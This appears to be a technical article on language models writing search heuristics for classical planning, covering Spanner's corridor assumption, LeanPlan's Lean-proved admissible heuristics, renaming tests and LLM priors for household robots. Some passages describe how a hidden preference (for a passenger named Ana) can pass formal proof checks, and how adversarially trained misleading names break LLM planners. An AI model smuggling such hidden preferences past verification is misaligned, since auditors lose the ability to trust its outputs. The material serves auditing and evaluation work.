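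A program written for corridors can avoid this trap by giving a state an infinite value when the spanners the worker carries and those ahead of him total fewer than the loose nuts. Suppose the corridor runs from A to B to the gate, with one spanner at A, another at B and two loose nuts at the gate. A worker who leaves A without the first spanner can't finish, and the rule correctly discards that state.

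If the map also has a path from the gate back to A and the worker starts at B, he can pick up the spanner there, tighten one nut, walk to A for the other spanner, and return to tighten the second nut. This plan takes eight actions. If the program still assumes that he cannot return to A, it counts one spanner for two nuts and discards the initial state. The planner then reports no plan, even though the task file includes the path back to A.

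The program in this example assumes that the places in every task form a corridor. Each competition task file lists the connections between places, so the corridor is part of the supplied model for that task. But the domain file doesn't require a corridor, so the program relies on future tasks resembling those already seen. Either the two sample tasks in the prompt or published descriptions of Spanner, which has been a public test domain for years, would be enough to suggest this assumption.

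One of the Spanner programs that Corrêa and colleagues print makes an even narrower assumption. It finds the worker by looking for an object named "bob". PDDL attaches no meaning to that name, so a task with a worker called "alice" would be equally valid. The program works because every worker in the competition is named "bob". A reader can find this assumption in the code, whereas a neural network would spread it over many weights.

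### Repairing a program with counterexamples

The number of training tasks solved doesn't show the language model why a program failed. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) instead check whether a heuristic is direct, meaning that a planner can start from the initial state, keep moving to successors with lower scores, and never get stuck before the goal, whichever lower-scoring successor it picks. With a direct heuristic, the planner doesn't need to keep a list of open states or backtrack.

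The lift formula (2 per waiting passenger, 1 per passenger aboard, 1 per other floor still to visit) is admissible but not direct. If the lift takes Ana straight to floor 3 and she gets out, the score is 3. Going back to floor 2 for Ben leaves it at 3, and moving to floor 1 raises it to 4. The planner is stuck because neither move lowers the score.

This check finds such a state by following every path along which the score falls on a training task. The language model then receives the state, its score and the scores of its successors, and writes a new program. One repair for the lift counts 4 for each waiting passenger and 2 for each passenger aboard, then subtracts 1 if someone can board or get out on the current floor. Boarding and getting out now always lower the score, and if nobody can do either, moving to a floor where somebody can lowers it by 1. The initial score is 7, but the best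 plan has six actions, so the repaired heuristic is no longer admissible. It may also lead the planner to the seven-action plan, in which Ana goes up first.

In 30 runs over ten domains, the repair loop needed an average of 3.4 programs per run, while the earlier method used a fixed 25. Evaluating them took about 11 minutes per domain instead of 206 hours of processor time. The programs were direct on nearly all the test tasks, many of which were much larger than the training tasks.

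This check is still only a test. It stops after 30 seconds on each training task, and a program passes if the check has found no counterexample by then. A program that relies on the corridor in Spanner would pass however many tasks with corridors it was tested on.

### Writing a heuristic together with its proof

LeanPlan, the October 2026 system that the lift formula comes from, replaces the tests with a proof. Pereira and colleagues use Lean, a programming language in which a person or program can also write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step.

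An ordinary program first translates the domain file into Lean, so the language model can't alter the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, then gets the translation, the training tasks and a library of general proofs. It writes a heuristic, a proof that the heuristic is admissible, and checks for the assumptions the proof needs. It compiles the code, runs the planner on the training tasks and revises its work until it finds nothing more to improve. An automated controller then rebuilds everything instead of relying on the agent's report, rejects any file that skips a proof or adds an axiom, and confirms that the assumption checks accept every training task. The heuristic must also do better on the training tasks than Scorpion, a leading optimal planner.

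For each domain, the agent ran for about 70 minutes on average, cost about $17, and tried about ten versions of the heuristic. Once the controller has accepted a heuristic, the planner can use it on any number of new tasks without the language model or a new proof.

Admissibility concerns all possible plans from a state, so it is hard to prove directly. The agent proves two simpler statements for every state that the task can reach:

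h(s) = 0 if *s* is a goal state

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) if action *a* leads from *s* to s′

where c(a) is the cost of the action. The second property is called consistency. In LeanPlan every action costs 1, so no action may lower the heuristic by more than 1. Applying the inequality along a plan with n actions gives

h(s₀) ≤ 1 + h(s₁) ≤ 2 + h(s₂) ≤ … ≤ n + h(sₙ) = n

because the last state is a goal state. The heuristic is therefore never larger than the length of any plan, including the shortest.

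### Why no action lowers the lift formula by more than one

The smallest lift task in the competition has four floors and one passenger, who wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3. The lift starts on floor 1.

| State | Waiting (2 each) | Aboard (1 each) | Other floors still to visit (1 each) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift on floor 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| Lift moves to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
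| Passenger boards | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lift moves to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Passenger gets out | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

Each action in this plan lowers the score by exactly 1. For the proof, the agent has to show that no action in any lift task can lower it by more, which means considering three kinds of action.

- A move changes neither passenger count. It can take one floor off the list, the one where the lift arrives, and may put the floor it leaves back on. The score falls by at most 1.
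- When a passenger boards, a count of 2 becomes a count of 1. The list of floors stays the same, because the current floor was never on it and the passenger's destination still has to be.
- When a passenger gets out, a count of 1 disappears. This happens on the current floor, so the list again stays the same.

The list must leave out the current floor. If the formula counted it, then with the lift on floor 2 and the passenger still waiting there, the score would be 2 + 2 = 4, although three actions are enough. Boarding would change the passenger's count and also remove floor 2 from the list, cutting the score to 2. Because the score would drop by two in one action, no valid proof of consistency could exist. LeanPlan also has a tool that goes through reachable states and reports any such drop, which the agent can use before attempting a proof.

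The arithmetic is easy, but the agent also has to prove that the counts change this way when the PDDL action runs, and that the proof applies to the compiled program the planner uses.

### Assumptions that the planner checks

The argument assumes that the lift is on only one floor at a time. PDDL doesn't require this, and a task file could put the lift on floors 2 and 3 at once. A passenger waiting on floor 2 could then reach floor 3 in two actions, by boarding and getting out, without the lift moving. A formula that took floor 2 as the current floor would estimate three actions, which is too high.

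In LeanPlan, such an assumption must be written as a check that the planner runs on every task before searching. The lift checks require, among other things, that the lift is on at most one floor, that no passenger starts on two floors and that every passenger in the goal has exactly one destination. If a task fails a check, the planner does not use the heuristic on it. The agent may choose which assumptions to make, as long as they hold for all the training tasks.

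In Spanner, LeanPlan's heuristic adds the number of loose nuts, the number of spanners the worker still has to pick up, and the distance to the gate. For an empty-handed worker at B, the score is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The heuristic also discards a state if there are fewer usable spanners in hand or still within reach than loose nuts. It works out distances and reachable places from the connections in the task file, so on the map with a path back to A, it counts both spanners and keeps the state. The proof doesn't rely on corridors, so the assumption checks for Spanner don't cover them.

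The proof rules out an unstated assumption about the map. If the program had treated every map as a corridor, the agent could not have completed the proof without adding a check for corridors. An auditor could have spotted the assumption from the added check or the incomplete proof, without studying the heuristic.

The checks also found a mistake in the competition's own data. One training task for Floortile, in which robots paint a floor, listed a tile as both clear and occupied by a robot, so a second robot could move onto it. The file was valid PDDL, so someone could notice the mistake only by already knowing that an occupied tile isn't supposed to be clear in Floortile. Pereira and colleagues reported the error and the organisers corrected it.

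### Results in old and new domains

Pereira and colleagues compared LeanPlan with Scorpion on 900 tasks from the ten competition domains, allowing five minutes per task. They also wrote three new domains and kept them unpublished until after the experiments, so that the domains could not be in the language model's training data. Both planners look for optimal plans, which is harder than finding any plan, so these numbers can't be compared with those for greedy search.

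| Domain | LeanPlan without a useful heuristic | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner (90 tasks) | 30 | 30 | 72 |
| Blocksworld (90) | 6 | 11 | 20 |
| Miconic, the lift domain (90) | 30 | 40 | 37 |
| Transport (90) | 8 | 17 | 14 |
| All ten competition domains (900) | 154 | 221 | 281 |
| Qubit Routing, new (90) | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| Orrery, new (90) | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns, new (90) | 8 | 26 | 25 |
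| All three new domains (270) | 8 | 51 | 67 |

Spanner accounts for 42 of the 60 extra competition tasks, which Pereira and colleagues attribute to the rule for discarding states with too few spanners. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still leads 209 to 191, but Scorpion does better in four of the ten domains. On the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13. These figures come from one run of the agent per domain, so it is unclear how much the heuristics would vary between runs.

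The planner rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns, where water must flow between tanks until certain levels are right. Pereira and colleagues counted them as unsolved. Scorpion solved one of the three, which explains its lead of one task in that domain. More varied training tasks might have prevented the rejections, since the controller would have discarded any heuristic that didn't cover those tasks. It is worth losing three tasks to know where the proof applies, because a planner without such checks might have returned a suboptimal plan.

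The new domains are good evidence that the language model can do more than recall published heuristics, but not that it used only the domain file. For Cisterns, it treated the excess water as goods to ship along a network and used a standard network flow algorithm, which it must have learned from its training text. By the definitions used here, the algorithm is help from outside data but not outside knowledge about the task, because network flow is mathematics and the bounds it gives follow from the actions in the file.

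The agent also missed facts that follow from the model. In Orrery, turning one wheel forward by a mark turns a coupled wheel back by one, and the goal is to line up all the wheels. The heuristic adds up how far each wheel is from its target mark and halves the total, rounding up, because each action moves two wheels. Two wheels that are 3 and 2 marks away give a score of 3. But each action leaves the sum of the wheel positions unchanged, apart from full turns, and the heuristic doesn't use this.

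### The limits of the proof

Combined with LeanPlan's general proofs about A*, a proof of admissibility shows that any plan the planner returns is valid and optimal in the supplied model. This holds for tasks of any size that pass the checks. The proof also partly solves the problem of discarded states. LeanPlan represents an infinite value by 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and the proof shows that a discarded state has no plan with fewer actions than that. A plan at least that long could still exist, so the planner reports only that it found no plan, not that none exists.

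The guarantee still depends on unproved parts: Lean's kernel and compiler, the program that reads the PDDL files, and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that an optimal plan in an inaccurate model may be unsafe or wasteful in reality.

The proof guarantees that no score exceeds the true cost in the model. Scores therefore cannot reflect facts that would raise them above that cost, such as the forklift's crates sliding off the ramp, but they can reflect outside knowledge that lowers them.

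The heuristic can still affect which of several equal-cost plans the planner returns, though consistency makes this harder. Suppose Ana and Ben are both aboard a lift that has reached floor 3. Lowering the heuristic value from 1 to 0 only for the state just after Ana exits would violate consistency, because her exit would then reduce the value from 2 to 0.

A more careful version passes. For this task, it subtracts 1 from the ordinary formula in every unfinished state except those in which Ben has got out and Ana hasn't. For every other task, it uses the ordinary formula. No action lowers the new score by more than 1, and the goal still has a score of 0. With both passengers aboard on floor 3, four actions have been taken and f is 4 + 1 = 5. If Ana gets out first, f is 5 + 0 = 5, and if Ben does, it is 5 + 1 = 6. A* therefore expands the state in which Ana has got out and returns the plan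 in which she leaves first. Lean would accept a correct proof for this program whether the preference for Ana was based on her job or had no reason behind it.

### Reading the program

An auditor would probably notice the preference for Ana in the code, since the program has to identify her somehow, and a name is the easiest identifier to find. A program could also favour whichever passenger the task file lists first, which looks like an ordinary programming choice. If the file's writer listed passengers by rank, the program would let senior staff out first.

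Herrmann and Pallez (2025) show in *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* that numbers can be harder to interpret than names. They studied programs from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that has a language model write thousands of programs and keeps improving the best. One of its tasks was bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin with enough room. In one set of tests, item sizes ranged from 20 to 100 and each bin held 150.

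The program scores each bin by the space that would be left after adding the item. It has ten thresholds and a score for each range, such as 4 if at most 2 units would be left, 0.95 if between 9 and 12 would, and 0.99 if more than 21 would. Anyone can follow a calculation like this, but the code gives no reason for the numbers. Herrmann and Pallez found that a much shorter program with two thresholds does roughly the same:

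1. If a bin would have at most 7 units left, use the one with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, use the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

The program therefore avoids leaving between 8 and 21 units. A gap smaller than the smallest item is wasted space, so a packer should leave either almost nothing or enough for another item. If the smallest item has size x, Herrmann and Pallez suggest thresholds of x/3 and x + 1, which are about 7 and exactly 21 for x = 20. The threshold of 21 reflects a fact about the training examples, that no item is smaller than 20, which is not part of the rules of bin packing. With items as small as 5, a gap of 10 would be useful, but the program would still avoid it.

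A second FunSearch program was harder to explain, because its last step subtracts each bin's score from the next one's. The result therefore depends on the order of the bins, which seems irrelevant to the problem. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that interpreting such programs is possible but perhaps not easy, and takes an expert who understands the problem.

Even so, an auditor can do more with a program than with a neural network. Probing AlphaZero's network showed which chess concepts its layers contained, but left open whether it used them. With a program, the auditor can change a threshold or delete a term and run the search again. If she removes the list of floors from the lift formula, she is left with twice the number of passengers waiting plus the number aboard. This is still admissible, because each waiting passenger has to board and get out and each passenger aboard has to get out,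 so any change in the search must come from the missing term. She may also have a proof that the heuristic is admissible, which testing a network cannot provide.

This advantage shrinks as the programs grow. LeanPlan's lift heuristic adds three counts, while its heuristic for Cisterns takes the largest of several dozen lower bounds, which it constructs for each task with a flow algorithm and a series of greedy selections. The kernel can confirm that the heuristic is admissible without anyone understanding how the program chose those bounds. Someone would have to read the whole program to find out whether the choice favours some plans for reasons outside the model.

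## Renaming every symbol: a test of what a language model reads into a problem

An auditor often can't tell from a heuristic's code whether the names in the planning problem influenced the heuristic. To find out, she can use the *renaming test*, replacing every name with a meaningless symbol and checking whether the scores change.

### Names are only labels in PDDL

PDDL uses names only to mark which statements are about the same thing. If an action deletes "(at truck2 depot)", the planner removes that statement from the state, just as it would remove "(p1 o4 o9)". PDDL has no built-in facts about the world, such as that trucks have wheels or that fuel burns. If a truck needs fuel to drive, the domain file has to include this as a precondition, which works under any name. Only numbers and PDDL's keywords, such as "and" and "not", have a fixed meaning.

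Let M be the supplied model and *s* a state. Let ρ be a renaming that gives every name its own new symbol and uses that symbol throughout. A heuristic that uses only the content of the supplied model must then satisfy

h(ρ(M), ρ(s)) = h(M, s)

The true remaining cost also satisfies this equation, because any plan for one version translates step by step into a plan of the same length for the other.

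For example, in Blocksworld, a standard test domain, a robot hand moves one block at a time. Three blocks named "anvil", "book" and "egg" are on the table, and the goal is to stack the anvil on the book and the book on the egg.

| | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | (on-table anvil), (on-table book), (on-table egg) | (p1 o1), (p1 o2), (p1 o3) |
| Goal | (on anvil book), (on book egg) | (p2 o1 o2), (p2 o2 o3) |
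| First action of the best plan | (pick-up book) | (a1 o2) |
| True remaining cost | 4 | 4 |
| Heuristic that counts unmet goal statements | 2 | 2 |
| Invented scores from a language model | 50 | 4 |

The counting heuristic passes the test. The language model in the last row gives a score of 50 because an anvil would crush an egg. No action in the domain file can break anything, so the model is using outside knowledge, prompted by the name "egg".

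Ordinary planners can also fail the test. The FF heuristic solves a simplified version of the problem, and its estimate can depend on which of several solutions it finds. If the program sorts objects alphabetically, renaming them may change which solution it finds and therefore its estimate. The auditor should check for this before blaming outside knowledge.

### Language models that plan on their own

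Most renaming experiments have tested language models that read the problem and write out a whole plan without a heuristic or an explicit search. Applying the results to heuristics inside a search is therefore an inference.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report the largest of these experiments in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they updated in 2026 with newer models. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight competition domains. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a standard program checked the plans. The researchers then replaced the names of all actions, predicates (the words for properties and relations, such as "on") and objects with random strings, and ran the test again.

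| Planner | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | None |

Renaming doesn't affect Scorpion Maidu or the other two classical planners in the comparison. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 solved far fewer tasks after renaming, a drop too large for chance to explain, so the ordinary names must have helped them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer, but the effect of renaming is less certain there because results in single domains moved in both directions. It solved four more Transport tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more Spanner tasks.

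The number of solved tasks also understates how much names help, because Gemini 3.1 Pro partly made up for missing names with more computation. It wrote much longer reasoning without them and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

It is unclear how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The other renaming experiments described below used models older than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Recognising a domain from its structure

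A language model may still recognise a familiar problem after its symbols are renamed. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain from structure alone. A grid in which an agent pushes boxes, for example, is probably Sokoban, whatever the actions are called. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

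After renaming, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141). If recognition were the main reason for its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. The model can evidently plan well in a domain it doesn't identify. But its written reasoning may be incomplete, so it could have recognised a domain without mentioning it.

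Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, tested recognition more directly. They gave DeepSeek-R1 task descriptions with deliberately misleading names and asked it to work out what each name stood for. It recovered most of the original meanings, even for sets of names that had made its plans fail. When they replaced the misleading names with its translations, it planned well again.

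A model that recognises a domain can use anything it has learned about that domain. Some of this knowledge follows from the rules, such as the well-known Blocksworld method of putting every block on the table before building the goal stacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this method. But a model that recognised Spanner could also assume that every map is a one-way corridor, which is true of the published tasks but doesn't follow from the rules, and renaming wouldn't prevent this.

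### What a drop in performance means

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 small Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing a larger share of the predicate and action names with meaningless tokens.

| Share of names replaced | Tasks solved (of 40) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
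| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

The shortest plan for each task was the same length throughout. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or broke the rules. With only 40 tasks, the slight rise at the end means little. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows, 52–80% and 26–55%, barely overlap.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the loss of meaning. That may be too strong, because renaming also changes the text in other ways. For example, random tokens may be harder to copy correctly, which would also produce malformed actions.

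Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, tested such changes on a much smaller language model, with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained it on problems and plans from ten domains, and it solved 82.9% of new tasks from those domains. A second copy, trained and tested with meaningless symbols, solved 71.4%. They trained a third copy with ordinary names but removed time stamps, brackets and the end marker from the plans. It solved 72.2%, almost as large a drop. In Blocksworld, this change of format cut the success rate from 90% to 4%.

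The effect of renaming also varied widely between domains. Success fell from 98% to 0% in Maintenance but rose from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld. Excluding Maintenance, the average falls from 81.2% with the original names to 79.3% with the new ones, so that one domain accounts for most of the overall drop.

Belcamino and colleagues used different symbols for every task, so "drive" might become "a_3" in one task and "a_7" in the next. The model therefore lost both the meaning of the word and the chance to learn what a fixed symbol does. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these two effects. An auditor could separate them by adding a version in which each symbol stays the same across all tasks in a domain.

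The choice of new names matters too. Obadinma and Zhu compared random English words with names that a second language model chose to mislead the planner. They trained the second model by rewarding it when the planner failed, and used a conventional solver to confirm that each renamed task still had a solution. The tasks were in ordinary English instead of PDDL. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 produced a valid plan in one attempt.

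| Task | Original names | Random words | Misleading names from the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Go to an object | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |

Random words remove most of the information in the names, and misleading names add false information. A planner that ignored names would do equally well in all three columns. The last column of the second row shows that DeepSeek-R1 does use names, but an auditor who tried only random words might conclude that it hardly does. An auditor should therefore try misleading names as well as meaningless ones.

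### A direct test inside a search

Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, ran the renaming test on heuristics. They had three language models each write ten Python programs for each of ten competition domains, and chose the best one for each domain using small training tasks. Some programs were value functions, which scored states for greedy best-first search. Others were policies, which picked the next action without a search. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with every name in the PDDL files replaced, so that "(at dog kitchen)", for example, became "(p2 o1 o3)".

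Hiding the names had mixed effects on the value functions. With the names hidden, the search solved at least three more of the 90 test tasks per domain in three domains and at least three fewer in two. Plan lengths were about the same. Policies improved by at least three tasks in one domain and got worse in two, Blocksworld and Satellite, where the loss was large.

This is better evidence about heuristics than any experiment in which the language model plans alone. It suggests that a developer can hide the names while a language model writes a heuristic and lose little performance. But it doesn't show that the programs were the same, because two value functions can solve the same number of tasks and still rank plans differently. The language models also wrote new programs for each version, so some of the differences between domains may come from chance variation in those programs.

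A language model can also score every state itself during the search. Debnath and colleagues tested something close to this by showing Qwen 2.5-72B 20 solved tasks from three domains, then asking it to rate the difficulty of tasks from three other domains between 0 and 100. One of those three was Mystery-Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with meaningless names. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the length of the shortest plan, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order. A classical heuristic reached 0.93. The language model could judge difficulty fairly well even with one domain's names hidden. But it rated only whole tasks, not the states within a search, and the study used different tasks for the two versions of Blocksworld, so this isn't a renaming test of a heuristic.

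### Names at writing time and at run time

If a language model writes the heuristic as a program, the auditor can rename things at two points. She can rename the symbols in the files before giving them to the model, to test whether names influenced the program it wrote. She can also leave the program unchanged and rename the objects in a new task, to test whether the program uses their names.

The Spanner program that Corrêa and colleagues print, which looks for a worker named "bob", fails the second test. It also finds nuts and spanners by looking for "nut" and "spanner" in the names of objects. Suppose a corridor runs from A to B to a gate with two loose nuts. The worker is at A, and there is a spanner at A and another at B. Following the code by hand gives these scores:

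| Objects renamed | Score of the initial state |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| The worker | Infinity |
| The nuts | 0 |
| The spanners | 2,000,000 |

The best plan has six actions in every case. If only the worker is renamed, the program treats every state as a dead end. If only the nuts are renamed, the program can't find them, so it gives every state a score of 0 and the search has no guidance. If only the spanners are renamed, the program adds a penalty of a million for each nut without a spanner.

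These scores depend on names, but they contain little knowledge about the world. The program uses the word "spanner" only to tell which objects are spanners, which the task file also states. A failed renaming test shows that names had an effect, but the auditor still has to find out what information the program took from them.

In this second test, she should either keep the predicate names or change them in the program too. Any program written specifically for this domain has to refer to "at", "link" and "loose" to read a state, so renaming them only in the files would break the program even if it used no outside knowledge.

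A program can also pass the second test even though names influenced how the language model wrote it. Suppose the model saw a top floor named "operating-theatre" and wrote a lift heuristic that favours passengers going to the top floor. The program never reads the floor's name, so renaming the floor later changes nothing. Only renaming it before the model writes the program can reveal the influence. If programs written without the name don't favour those passengers, the name probably caused the preference.

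The comparison needs many programs, because a language model can write different ones from the same prompt. The auditor could request 25 with ordinary names and 25 with meaningless ones, translate the meaningless names back to the ordinary ones, and run all 50 programs on the same states. If programs from different sets differ more than programs from the same set, the names made a difference.

*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) describes a method that makes heuristics less likely to rely on one domain's names. The paper has language models repeatedly rewrite C++ heuristics that are meant to work in any domain, and tests them on eight domains not used in their development. Looking for the name "bob" would not help such a heuristic in the other domains.

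### Changed and unchanged scores

If a deterministic program changes even one score after a complete renaming, it must have used the names. A language model that scores states directly may give different scores when the names stay the same, so the auditor has to measure that variation first.

Suppose repeated scores for one state have a standard deviation of 2. With 20 scores for each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 · √(2/20), or about 0.63. She would usually miss a real shift of half a point, and would need 128 scores per version for that shift to equal two standard errors. Small shifts matter because a one-point difference in one score changed the greedy search's plan in the lift example.

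An unchanged score is less informative. In the corridor example, a language model might recognise Spanner under any names and write the same mistaken rule each time. It might also have learned about the corridor from the example tasks in its prompt. Either way, the two versions of the program would agree, and both would contain an assumption that the domain file doesn't support.

A developer can also give the language model only renamed files from the start, so that nobody has to test whether it used the names. This would prevent the language model from giving the stack on the egg a score of 50. If the egg is fragile, the developer can add a rule to the domain file that nothing may go on top of it, and the planner will follow it whatever the egg is called.

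### Other inputs to restrict

The prompt that Corrêa and colleagues use for writing heuristics names the domain in its instructions as well as in the PDDL files, so renaming symbols only in the files would leave "Spanner" in the first sentence of the instructions.

Comments can reveal the domain too. The Mystery-Blocksworld prompt used by Debnath and colleagues still contained the comment "Blocks planning domain" and the name "mystery-blocks". Qwen 2.5-14B, a smaller model, solved 40% of the Blocksworld tasks but none in Mystery-Blocksworld, even with these clues. A stronger model might have made better use of them. The auditor should delete all comments and rename the domain, the task and the files.

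The order in which a file lists objects or initial statements may also carry information, even though it has no meaning in PDDL. If an office lists lift passengers by rank, numbering them o1, o2 and o3 in the same order preserves their rank. The auditor should assign the numbers at random and shuffle the lists. Shuffling may change how the planner breaks ties, so she should shuffle several times and look for a consistent effect.

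Example tasks are harder to restrict because the language model needs them to learn what the files look like. In early trials, Corrêa and colleagues found that a single example sometimes led the model to infer wrong patterns about object names and the form of the goal, so they included two. Two examples can still share a pattern, as with the corridor in Spanner. A developer could generate tasks that vary everything the domain file allows, including maps with loops and workers with different names, and should record which tasks she used so that others can look for patterns she missed.

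Repeated attempts add more text to the prompt. In the repair loop of Pereira and colleagues, each new prompt contains the counterexample, the task on which the last program failed, and all the earlier programs. If the first program begins with the comment "a heuristic for Blocksworld", renaming the task files in the second round does not hide the domain, because the model still sees that comment. The renaming has to cover the whole exchange, and the developer has to start again if a real name appears in any prompt.

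The developer can't hide the problem's structure, because that structure is the supplied model. If a language model might recognise it, she can test the same method on unpublished domains, as LeanPlan did. Success there would show that the method doesn't depend on recognising a published domain, but it wouldn't show what the language model contributed on the familiar ones.

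## Language models as action priors: household tasks and formal proofs

A language model can also guide a search while it runs, instead of writing a heuristic in advance. The model receives each new state as text and suggests which actions to try first. These suggestions serve as the policy prior and may draw on anything the model learned from its training text.

For some tasks, general knowledge is the reason to use a language model. *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (2025) says language models have an advantage over traditional planners because they store a great deal of general knowledge and can use the meaning of the words in a task. If someone renamed "fridge" to "o3", a robot looking for milk would lose its best clue. In mathematics, everything a proof needs follows from the axioms, so general knowledge only helps to find the proof sooner.

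### A robot looking for an apple

Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, used GPT-3.5 to guide a simulated household robot. Their program has a list of the rooms and furniture and a set of rules for actions. For example, the robot must be close to the fridge to open it and must have empty hands to pick something up. A typical goal is to put an apple in the fridge. The program doesn't have the apple's location, and the robot can't see into closed cupboards.

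The program therefore prompts the language model several times for where each object might be, counts how often each place comes up, and turns the counts into probabilities. These probabilities make up the program's *belief*. Any place missing from the answers gets a value of 0.001, so that the search can still consider it.

Suppose the apple could be in 20 places, and the answers name the fridge six times and the kitchen table four times. The program assigns 0.6 to the fridge, 0.4 to the table and 0.001 to each of the other 18 places. If the robot finds the apple in neither the fridge nor on the table, the program sets both values to zero and rescales the rest. The robot can keep looking, but the remaining places are now equally likely, at 1/18 each.

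The search draws possible arrangements of the house from this belief and simulates the robot's actions in them. At each step it uses AlphaZero's selection rule, with a prior from the language model. To get the prior, the program gives the language model a description of the goal, the actions so far and the visible objects, and prompts it for the next action. The model's output is in ordinary words, so the program matches each output to the legal action closest in meaning. Zhao and colleagues' published code sets c, the rule's weight for exploration, to 24 and runs 100 simulations with a maximum depth of 20 steps. Beyond the tree, the program estimates values by simulating random actions.

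On complex and unfamiliar tasks, this combination did far better than either tree search without a language model or a language model choosing actions without search. The test favoured it in one respect, though, because the simulator places objects according to a "pre-defined commonsense distribution", as Zhao and colleagues explain in their supplement. The results therefore show that GPT-3.5's predictions of where objects are fit the simulator designers' idea of a normal home, which may not describe a particular family's kitchen.

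### What the belief changes and what the prior changes

Knowledge in the belief affects the plan differently from knowledge in the prior. Suppose the robot needs a cup that is in either the kitchen cabinet or the dishwasher, and let p be the probability that it is in the cabinet. Checking the cabinet costs 4, checking the dishwasher costs 3, and the robot checks the second place only if the cup isn't in the first. The expected cost is 4 + 3(1 − p) if the robot starts with the cabinet and 3 + 4p if it starts with the dishwasher.

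| Probability that the cup is in the cabinet | Cost, cabinet first | Cost, dishwasher first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no knowledge) | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 80% (from a language model) | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The belief changes which plan is best, and a longer search would confirm the change. The prior doesn't appear in either formula. If the belief is 50% and the prior strongly favours the cabinet, a short search may still send the robot there first, but a search with enough simulations would find that starting with the dishwasher is better.

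An auditor can separate the effects of the belief about where objects are from those of the action prior by running the search again, once with equal probabilities for all places and once with equal priors for all actions. She can also test the belief by counting the cups in each place across a hundred kitchens. If the designers write the probabilities into the supplied model, the people who live in the house can correct them. The prior is harder to test this way because it guides the search and makes no claim about the house.

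Some of the knowledge in the belief may come from the prompt. In the example they print, Zhao and colleagues tell the language model that a strawberry may be in the fridge or on the kitchen table, and then ask about an apple. If the model answers "fridge or kitchen table", it may have copied the locations given for the strawberry.

The prior caused most of the failed runs. In one, the language model suggested walking to a fork that wasn't in view. The program replaced this with the closest legal action, walking to a knife, and the robot repeated that action again and again. In another run, the belief wrongly placed the apple in the living room or the bedroom, so the robot searched both before it went to the kitchen.

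### When the goal is a guess too

In *Tru-POMDP*, Tang, He and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated robot vaguer requests, such as preparing the kitchen for a party. The language model, GPT-4.1, guesses which objects the person wants, where they should go and where the hidden ones are now. Each combination of guesses is a hypothesis, weighted by the product of the model's confidence in the choice of objects and in their current locations. If the model gives 0.5 to "cups and crisps", 0.8 to the cups being in the cabinet and 0.5 to the crisps being in a drawer, the hypothesis's weight is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2 before rescaling.

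When the robot opens a drawer, the program deletes every hypothesis that conflicts with what the robot observes. It queries the language model for more hypotheses only when the total weight of the remaining ones falls below a threshold such as 0.3. If that total is 0.2, the program divides the other 0.8 among the new hypotheses.

Before the search starts, the language model writes a C++ function that picks a sensible action in any task of this kind. The search runs this function, instead of querying the language model, to estimate how each sequence of actions would continue. People can read the function before the robot moves, as they can with the heuristics for classical planning.

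Tang and colleagues tested the program on 300 tasks in five kitchens, and it did better than all the other methods they tried. Zhao and colleagues' planner exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task because it queried the language model so often. The test therefore didn't measure how good its plans would have been with more time.

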